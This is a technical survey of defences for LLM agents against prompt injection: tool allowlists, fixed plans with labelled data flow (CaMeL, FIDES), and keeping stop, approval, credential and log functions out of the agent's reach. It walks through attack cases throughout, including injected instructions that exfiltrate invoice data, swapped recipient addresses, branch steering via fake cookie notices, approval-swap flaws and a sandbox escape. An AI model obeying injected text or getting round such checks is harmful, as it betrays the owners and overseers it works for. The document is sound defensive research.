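A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, decides whether a change enlarges the set. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only when

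$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Outside text therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that adversarial tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. How well the solver's check prevents this depends on how well the approver judges each change.

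On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every enlargement of the policy, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to these results, which mainly reflect how well GPT-4o writes policies. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and each enlargement. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

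Some allowlists for a single task can be made without a model. For agents that answer email, Nylas recommends that the program take the permitted recipients from the sender and reply-to fields of the original message and let the agent write only the text. An instruction hidden in the email then cannot add an address. However, the sender controls those fields, so an attacker who emails the agent directly becomes a permitted recipient, and the agent could still include private information in its reply. Nylas gives no test results for the method.

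Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a language in which users write their own rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the shop might be:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger Refund
check amount_over_50
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The program then asks a person before any refund above $50. The shop's developer has to supply the code behind `amount_over_50`. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, so it works more like a blocklist than an allowlist.

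Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. For an agent that writes and runs Python, they used 750 risky requests in 25 categories, and the rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs. For an agent that controls a robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. The researchers wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks in the test, so the Python result shows that the rule language can express such limits, but not that an owner would think of them beforehand.

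### Who writes the policy

A program enforces a rule even if the rule is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that its own rules always give the same answer for the same facts, but that the answer can be wrong if an exception is missing. A shop with one agent and a few tools can write its policy by hand and have a second person read it. Nobody can do that for every request to a personal assistant, so Progent and Sapien use a model to write the policy.

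Models write useful policies with gaps in them. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the AgentSpec rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, about 96% of the rules' interventions were correct, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. In Sharma and colleagues' test, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies, Progent left open 10.3% of the weighted total of unneeded calls when each call was counted at the earliest point where it could occur. Measured throughout each task, as Progent's policy narrows, the figure was 3.4%. Progent would have let through 34 of the 609 attacks. In the landlord task, it would have allowed a rent of zero as well as the correct 1,200.

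Sapien's policy writer sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's text cannot reach it, but it also has to guess what the data will look like. One policy expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury", and a mismatch like this can block the correct booking. Another policy misnamed a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues say that checking policies against the tools' definitions would catch misnamed parameters.

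Other systems check the model's work before using it. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules and a solver looks for any way they could violate fixed security conditions. The rules go into use only if the solver finds none, though people still have to choose the right conditions. Tests give weaker assurance than a solver. *NOMOS* (2026) criticises a system in which a model writes the examples used to test its own rules, because the tests give assurance only for the cases those examples cover.

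### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An allowlist that checks each call separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The list permits the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable, yet the email would disclose the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

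The simplest response is to avoid giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against this combination and say that most of the risk disappears if no component has all three. If an agent needs all three, the monitor can keep a record of earlier steps. A rule in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) blocks any path from a tool that reads sensitive data to the email tool, however many steps come between.

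Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so the monitor records that `report.csv` contains material from the raw rows. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Some harmless files will look sensitive, because a file inherits a source's history even if the agent copied nothing from that source.

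They also tested whether people would notice such sequences, using 960 decisions by 80 volunteers. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a summary that connected the steps to the result. The advantage of the summary over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference includes zero.

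Sapien writes the permitted order of steps into the policy. For a request to refund the person who sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's records. Tiffany and colleagues tested this under harsh assumptions, with an attacker in full control of the agent and able to fool every check that used a model on untrusted text. They compared it with a list of tool names that a model wrote for each task:

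| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by tool names | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, because its attacks use tools that the task itself needs. On each benchmark, over 80% of the attacks that still succeeded depended on the meaning of some text. For example, no rule about which files the agent may write can prevent an attack that aimed to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a file the agent had to write.

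Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that even a complete record of one run is sometimes not enough. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its owner is free but not why the owner is busy. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free. The assistant offers Tuesday if the owner's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is proper by itself, but somebody who knows the pattern can work out the reason for the appointment. The policy that forbids this compares any two runs *t* and *t*′:

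$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \wedge D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \Rightarrow \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi is the private context, and *D* selects the part of it that the agent may use for that purpose. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α selects the features of it that matter, such as which day the agent offers. A single run always satisfies the formula because it matches itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any of these leaks.

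To catch these leaks, a monitor must compare runs or accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message after the agent has read the private calendar. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guardrails, and none compares runs. The theorem does not affect refund caps or rules about paths, which a monitor can check within one run if it keeps the right records. In a separate test, an agent broke a rule about the combined effect of its steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combined effect stopped every violation.

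### What products enforce

Most deployed agents have no strict allowlist. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the model itself or improvised input checks in the application currently determine whether a tool call runs. *Tether* reports that in many production agents, a second model reviews proposed commands before they run. The second model can interpret terminal commands that a simple rule cannot.

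Claude Code's Auto mode uses a classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment that the user has declared. Sharma and colleagues found that it still allowed 30.1% of the weighted total of unneeded calls, compared with 35.5% for a list of tool names, and would have let through 74 of 581 attacks. The agent completed 89.0% of ordinary tasks with Auto mode and 92.4% without it. Auto mode's score covers fewer calls than the others because the agent did not always make the calls that the researchers asked for. The classifier may also perform better in normal use, since AgentDojo's office and banking tasks differ from the coding work that Claude Code mainly does.

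Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to run default deny on a large scale. Both are systems for writing policies that ordinary code enforces, but the agent's owner still has to supply the policy. Nylas's email service stores no rules about an agent's recipients, so a developer who wants a recipient list must add one to the program that calls the service.

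## Fixing the plan before outside text is read

Even with a good allowlist, an agent chooses its next permitted action after reading whatever a service has sent. In several designs, the agent instead plans its steps from the owner's request alone, before reading any outside text. Text that arrives later may fill in a value, such as a date or a name, but it may not add, drop or reorder a step. These designs protect the control flow (which actions run, in what order and under what conditions). The data flow (the values passed between actions) is harder to protect.

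### Committing to the steps

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collect six design patterns for agents that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security guarantees with current models, so each pattern restricts the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

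In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before making any. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the list has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John's address. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an order to forward the inbox, the agent can't carry it out because the list has no call for that. The invitation can still change what John receives, because the model that writes the email has read it.

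As with allowlists, fixing only the names of the tools gives much weaker protection. Suppose the user wants tax documents moved into one folder, and the agent commits to a search command and a move command. A malicious file could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which the model discards every tool it does not expect to need. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20.

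*PlanGuard* (2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop and uses the plan as a check. A separate planner sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the actions the task should need. A program then compares each action the agent attempts with the list. An exact comparison would reject actions over harmless differences, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", so *PlanGuard* adds a second check.

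### One model to plan and one to read

An agent often has to interpret outside text, for instance to find an address in an email. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the owner's request and has the tools, but the outside text goes only to the reader, which has no tools. An ordinary program runs between them and stores the reader's answers in named variables. The planner can write "send the email to `$VAR`" without receiving the address, and the program inserts it when making the call.

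If the reader can return only a yes or a no, an attacker can do very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices by giving each file to a separate reader, which answers whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which its author could also have done by sending a fake one.

### One request through CaMeL

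CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the two-model design. The planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter that runs the program labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from (its sources) and who may receive it (its readers). Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on these labels.

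Suppose an owner keeps meeting notes in a shared file that several people can edit, and tells the agent "email Bob the report he asked for". The plan might look like this:

```python
notes  = read_file("meeting-notes")
to     = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
name   = ask_reader("File name of the report Bob wants", notes)
report = read_file(name)
send_email(to=to, subject="Your report", attachment=report)
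```

1. The planner writes the program from the request and the tool descriptions. It has to know in advance what format each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that AgentDojo's tool descriptions lack this information and that somebody has to add it, once for each set of tools.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels them as untrusted, because people other than the owner can edit them.
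3. The reader finds an address in the notes. The interpreter stores it in `to`, with the notes as its source.
4. The reader finds the file name in the same way, and the interpreter opens the report. The report's label lists the people who already have access to it.
5. The interpreter asks the policy about the email. Suppose the policy requires that the address come from a trusted source or belong to somebody who may already read the attachment. Bob has access to the report, so the email goes out.

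Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the owner's inbox to a stranger, Eve. The reader may well follow the instruction, but it can only return text. If that text is not an email address, the program stops with an error and Bob gets no report. The line never reaches the planner, and the program has no forwarding step.

A false value is more dangerous. If someone replaces Bob's address in the notes with Eve's, the reader returns a well-formed address and the program runs exactly as written. Only the policy, which checks the labels, can stop the email. The policy blocks it because the address came from the notes and Eve has no access to the report. If the whole company, including Eve, had access to the report, the policy would allow the email. If someone changes the file name instead of the address, Bob may receive an outdated draft, or a confidential file that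 he is allowed to open but did not ask for.

The safest remedy is to take the address from a source other than the outside text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that looks up colleagues' addresses in a contact book it keeps between tasks. This does not work for facts that exist only in outside text. In some of the paper's tests, the user wants to install a plug-in for a text editor, but the top answer on Reddit links to a malicious copy, and fake replies vouch for it. The link is the type of value the plan asked for, so it passes the type check.

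CaMeL can also label data incorrectly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. They also found a leak in CaMeL's error recovery. When a program fails, CaMeL runs a new one with clean labels, even though the new program depends on what happened in the old one. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to analyse a program before it runs.

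### What FIDES and ACE add

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time. The planner receives trusted results directly, but the host program replaces any untrusted field, such as the body of an email, with a variable name. The planner can therefore react to trusted facts as they arrive, which CaMeL's planner cannot do because it writes its whole program in advance.

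FIDES also gives labels a precise arithmetic. Each value has a label (*i*, *S*), where *i* is T for trusted or U for untrusted and *S* is the set of people who may read it. A value made from two others gets the label

$$(i_1,S_1)\sqcup(i_2,S_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\;S_1\cap S_2)$$

and the combined *i* is U if either part is. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dana another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. The policy then applies two rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, are trusted. A message may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*. An owner can relax the rule on arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

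FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are honest. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption by planning in two stages. A model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, with placeholders such as "a tool that sends email". A second stage matches each placeholder to an installed tool, judging each pair separately so that one tool's description cannot keep another tool out of the plan. A program then checks the complete plan before anything runs. It would reject a plan that passes bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data, provided the user had labelled the data and the tool correctly.

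ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results, and its best combination of models completed 75.2% of the users' requests. It blocked every attack because no model ever reads a tool's output. The system treats the output only as a number or a string to pass along, so it could not summarise a customer's complaint.

### Utility, attacks and tokens

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model and under attack, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack it was designed to stop succeeded. Later tests also found CaMeL secure, but not always as useful. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only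 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the usual loop of one tool call at a time, completed 59 and had a low attack success rate, though higher than CaMeL's.

Garby and colleagues' tests show how much of this cost comes from the policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off, alongside their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its rules:

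| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

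The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, so small differences mean little, but turning on the policies clearly halved CaMeL's utility. A fixed plan should stop the attack without any policy in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Only the other 47 combinations therefore really test the policies.

Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o. FIDES without policies let through 21 genuine attacks, and none with them. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking, and the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads:

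| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted text works much better than refusing to act after reading it, except in travel tasks, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent's actions. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

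*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, the most of any defence the paper compared.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested these systems against fixed lists of old attacks. This matters more for the values a program uses than for its steps, because a more sophisticated injection still cannot add a line to a program that the planner has already written, but it may well supply a more effective false value.

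### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks through a graphical interface normally looks at the screen before every action, but a blind planner cannot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear. At each branch, the program queries a vision model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching path. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with about five calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

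On the OSWorld benchmark of computer tasks, an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks. The adapted system solved 28% of these on a single attempt and 57% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. An owner would need a way to pick the successful attempt, and failed attempts may leave changes behind. The design used 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, while a version that planned one step at a time, as FIDES does, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner at every step.

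The plan's branches give an attacker a new target. Foerster and colleagues call the attack branch steering: a web page deceives the vision model into reporting something that sends the program down the wrong branch. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so the step meant to dismiss cookie notices clicked through to the attacker's site. Policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates has no meaning they could check. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some fake notices, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past even a second vision model.

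### "Do what this ticket asks"

Suppose the shop's owner tells the support agent to open a ticket and do what it asks. The planner cannot write the program, because the steps are in the ticket and the planner may not read it. Costa and colleagues define the difficulty exactly. Let *D* be the set of situations the agent might find, and ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) the sequences of tool calls that would complete task *t* in situation *d*. The planner can fix its steps in advance only if

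$$\bigcap_{d\in D}\llbracket t\rrbracket(d)\neq\varnothing$$

so at least one sequence has to work in every situation. "Email Bob the report" passes, if a call with a variable in it counts as the same call whatever the variable contains. The ticket fails, since no single sequence both refunds one customer and changes another's delivery address.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the steps of an email and calendar assistant would depend on untrusted data. That may be right for an assistant that mostly searches and summarises, but over 40% of the tasks in AgentDojo's banking and Slack workplaces have steps that depend on such data.

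A capable planner may find a way around the restriction, which is worse than failing. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that had the reader interpret each instruction and then called the matching tool. The plan stayed fixed, but the file's contents determined the actions, and an injected instruction succeeded. Leaving the actions open is also risky for ordinary agents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the actions open, but only 13.9% where the request was fully specified.

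### Choosing from a fixed menu

The shop can write the possible actions in advance and let a ticket's content determine which one runs. The reader sorts each ticket into "refund", "replace", "answer a question" or "pass to a person", and the planner sees only that category. The refund program then applies the shop's usual limits. FIDES supports this approach by including in each value's label how much information the value can carry, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text but refuse free text from the same source.

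If a program asks *n* questions with *k* options each, outside text can select at most *k*ⁿ routes through it, so the owner can count the possible damage. That is four routes for one question with the shop's four-option menu and 1,024 for ten yes-or-no questions. The owner could review four routes, but hardly a thousand. A dishonest customer can still get "refund" selected by lying, as they could with a human clerk. Costa and colleagues left menus out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them, so their results do not show how well menus work.

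### Replanning within limits

Plans also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a tool being down. Letting the planner read the error message would again give injected text a way to reach it. Randori avoids some failures by first testing its program in a simulated copy of the world, where every reply is trustworthy, and running it for real only once it works there.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) restricts what an agent can report when it fails in the live system. One orchestrator gives subtasks to several agents, some of which may be malicious. An agent that fails picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives a standard template for that reason with the permitted repairs. The planner can change only the steps that have not yet run, and the new plan must again satisfy the owner's policies on tools and on which agent may receive which output.

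Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on tasks that need replanning. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve, which can replan only within limits set at the start, and 35.0% for an undefended system. Without attacks, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks and ControlValve 54.3%. Most of the successful attacks worked through the agents' outputs, which Kaer does not check by default. Adding a model to check those outputs raised the block rate from about 87% to 96.8%. Kaer would help the shop when a refund service fails halfway through a job. It cannot pass a ticket's request to the planner, because no entry in a fixed list of failures could contain that request.

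### Asking the owner

An owner can also authorize a particular source in advance to direct a particular action. Randori's planner can write such an exception into its program before it reads anything, for example to let a bill set the payment amount. Without these exceptions, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks on Randori used such an exception. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent was still doing what the user had asked when it followed the file.

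Asking a person at the time of the action lets them judge the actual text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this suits a desktop program better than a voice assistant. Even a careful reader may miss data hidden in invisible characters. Frequent questions also tire people, who may then approve unsafe actions.

The best arrangement for the shop is probably to combine a menu with staff review. Tickets that fit the menu go through without anyone reading them. A staff member reads each of the others and types a request, such as "refund order 4417 and send a new lamp", which the planner can turn into a fixed plan. The agent saves little time on unusual tickets, but a stranger's text never determines its steps.

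### Adoption

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues mentioned a deployed form of FIDES that treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can undo the protection.

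The slow uptake is understandable. Narisetty and colleagues classify CaMeL as requiring a rewrite of the agent and FIDES as requiring a new planner, whereas Progent's rules for individual tool calls can go in front of an existing agent. Writing the policies also takes expert knowledge, as Foerster and colleagues note, and users differ in what they are willing to share. The coding agents on McKerchar's list would be especially hard to convert, because a programmer who asks for a bug fix usually cannot say which files need changing until the agent has read the code.

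## Keeping safety-critical functions out of a service's reach

An allowlist or a fixed plan protects the shop only if the agent cannot rewrite the list or approve its own exceptions. Six functions therefore need extra protection: stopping the agent, setting its permissions, holding its credentials, approving its actions, keeping its logs, and maintaining the instruction files it loads repeatedly.

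The criterion is that no message arriving through a task channel can change any of the six. A task channel is any path that brings the agent work or material to work on, including tickets, web pages, tool results and most chats. Indirect changes count too, such as when the agent edits its own settings file because of something in a ticket. An owner can test a setup by assuming that the model obeys every message it reads and tracing what the agent's tools and logins would let it alter.

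Taken literally, this would rule out some useful things. Every ticket adds a line to the log, and a strange one may trip an automatic stop. These effects are acceptable because they add to the record or tighten the limits:

| Function | What a task message may lead to | What it must never lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | An automatic stop after suspicious behaviour | A restart, or a stop order that has no effect |
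| Permissions | A shorter list for the current task | A longer list or a higher limit |
| Credentials | Use of a login for a permitted call | A new login, or a copy of one in the agent's context |
| Approvals | A request that a person sees | An answer to that request |
| Logs | A new entry | An edited or deleted entry |
| Standing instruction files | A proposed change | A change that takes effect without the owner |

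Progent handles permissions in this way, since its policies can shrink at once but need approval to grow.

To meet the criterion, an owner has to run the six functions in software under a different account from the agent's. For example, a small program can hold the shop's payment key, accept refund requests and apply the limits. The agent can request a refund but never receives the key, so no ticket can make it leak the key.

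### Shutdown systems in industry

Process plants have worked on the same principle for decades. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as oil and chemicals. In such a plant, an ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, and operators adjust it all day. A safety instrumented system has the narrower job of taking the plant to a safe state, for instance by closing a valve, when a measurement passes a limit. IEC 61511 requires enough separation between the two that the ordinary control system cannot compromise the safety system.

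Some arithmetic shows why the separation matters. Let *f* be how often ordinary control fails, *q* the chance that the shutdown system then fails by itself, and β the share of control failures whose cause also disables the shutdown system. Accidents occur at the rate

$$f\,[\beta+(1-\beta)\,q]$$

Suppose a plant's control system fails once in ten years and its shutdown system fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently (β = 0), the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the shutdown system (β = 0.1), the plant has an accident about once in 92 years. For an agent whose only stop mechanism is a sentence in its prompt, β could be close to 1, because text that misleads the model about its task can also mislead it about that sentence.

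Safety functions that are separate on paper can still be reachable in practice. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers over the network and tried to reprogram them with malware now known as Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but it was set to allow it. The plant shut down, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

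Industrial safety systems are a better guide to where an agent's stop mechanism should be than to when it should operate. Engineers can state a pressure limit as one number, but nobody has a comparable measurement for agent misbehavior.

### Four roles between the agent and the computer

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The design assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps after a prompt injection, and divides the work among four roles:

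1. The planner drafts an action, either as an ordinary command or as a structured record with an operation, full file paths and arguments.
2. The policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

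The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the log.

Testing revealed two flaws in the approval system. At first, an approval covered the description of an action, so the agent could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents. In two of seven such tests, the altered file deleted a decoy. An approval now covers the exact bytes that will run, and none of the seven altered files ran after the fix. Approvals were also reusable, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. It blocked all of them once each approval was limited to a single use.

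Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. The headline result comes from 117 of them, in which the agent disguises a dangerous command, for example by using a short form of a file name or by doing the job in Python. The 54 legitimate tasks measure the cost:

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
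| All four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large drop. A gate that checks commands can miss one written in an unfamiliar way, but the operating system detects which file a program is trying to change, however the agent wrote the command.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, and a partial test on the real one gave mixed support. Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands, of which 66 gave a usable result, and five took effect (7.6%). The two rates are similar partly by luck, since none of the five cases the model predicted was among those that occurred. Three of the five commands deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and stray files made a fourth hard to interpret. The fifth was a real escape. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletion only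 on the same disk volume, so the command deleted a file on another volume without any error. A paired test gives stronger evidence that the sandbox matters. When Jing turned it off, 45 of 88 commands went from refused to executed, and none went the other way.

After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Jing's results fit this advice, since the sandbox stopped many attacks that the gate missed, but it still let a deletion through.

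The drawback was that the sandbox refused six of 54 tasks, or 11.1%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 22%. The gate refused none. It allowed work in the temporary folder as well as the workspace, while the sandbox let the agent write only in its working folder. An owner could presumably recover some of these tasks by giving both the same boundary. The figures also leave out the time people spend on approvals, because Jing counted an action as executed whenever the gate asked for approval. This makes the attack figures pessimistic, since a person would refuse some of those requests.

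The convention also affects the comparison with models that had only an instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. Three recent models let through 53, 56 and 59 of 59 disguised attacks, but these counts include requests that a person might have refused. Jing did not test agents that collude, so the results do not cover a system in which one agent approves another's requests.

### One chat for tasks and approvals

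The channels feature in Claude Code is a hard case for the criterion because a single chat can carry both tasks and approvals. When the agent needs permission for a tool call, Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes what happens:

1. Claude Code opens a dialog in the owner's terminal and sends the channel the same request with an ID of five random letters.
2. The channel's program forwards the request and the ID to the owner's phone.
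3. The owner replies "yes" or "no" with the ID.
4. The program recognises the format and passes the verdict to Claude Code, which applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

The verdict never reaches the model, and any reply in another format goes to the model as an ordinary message. Each ID is five letters long and drawn from a set of 25 letters, so there are about 9.8 million possible IDs. A customer's email that a colleague forwards to the chat could contain the word "yes", but it is very unlikely to contain the right ID.

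The content of a task message therefore cannot approve anything, but its sender can. Anthropic advises owners to list only people they trust to approve actions. If the shop's manager adds a junior colleague so that he can send the agent small jobs, the colleague can also approve a refund that the manager meant to check. A thief with the manager's unlocked phone could order a refund and then approve it, so one person would hold the two roles that Jing separates.

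A developer can solve the colleague's case with two lists, one of people who may send tasks and a shorter one of people who may approve them. The channel's program checks each verdict against the shorter list before passing it on. The lists don't stop the thief, because the manager is on both. For large payments, the approval has to come through a different device or login from the one that carries tasks.

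Claude Code already asks whether to trust a project or accept a new tool server only in the local terminal, not in the chat. An approval or denial sent from the chat applies to a single call, so someone with a stolen phone cannot permanently widen the agent's permissions by approving calls in the chat.

An approver also needs to see what the request does. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.211 cut the preview of a tool call's input to 200 characters, which could hide a dangerous ending. Newer versions send inputs of up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer inputs, they send the beginning and the end and note how much is missing. They also neutralise invisible characters. An attacker could still hide something in the middle of a very long command, so a careful approver would refuse any request with missing text.

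In OpenClaw's design for approvals, every screen and chat resolves approval requests through the same gateway service. The code that runs the agent can only request approval, wait and apply the verdict. Approvals and other messages can therefore share a chat app, provided that ordinary code separates them and checks who sent them before the model reads any of them.

### An agent that edits its own standing tasks

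OpenClaw's task list, `HEARTBEAT.md`, fails the criterion indirectly. When a stranger's Moltbook post becomes a standing task, the agent makes the change with its own file tool, and nothing on Moltbook connects to the owner's computer.

The simplest fix is to make the file read-only for the agent's account, though the agent then cannot add even harmless entries on request. One compromise is to have the agent write proposed entries to a separate file, which the host program never loads as instructions, and let the owner copy over the ones worth keeping. Another is to let the agent add only harmless types of entry, such as a reminder that messages the owner at a set time, so that a stranger could cause an annoying message but not a payment.

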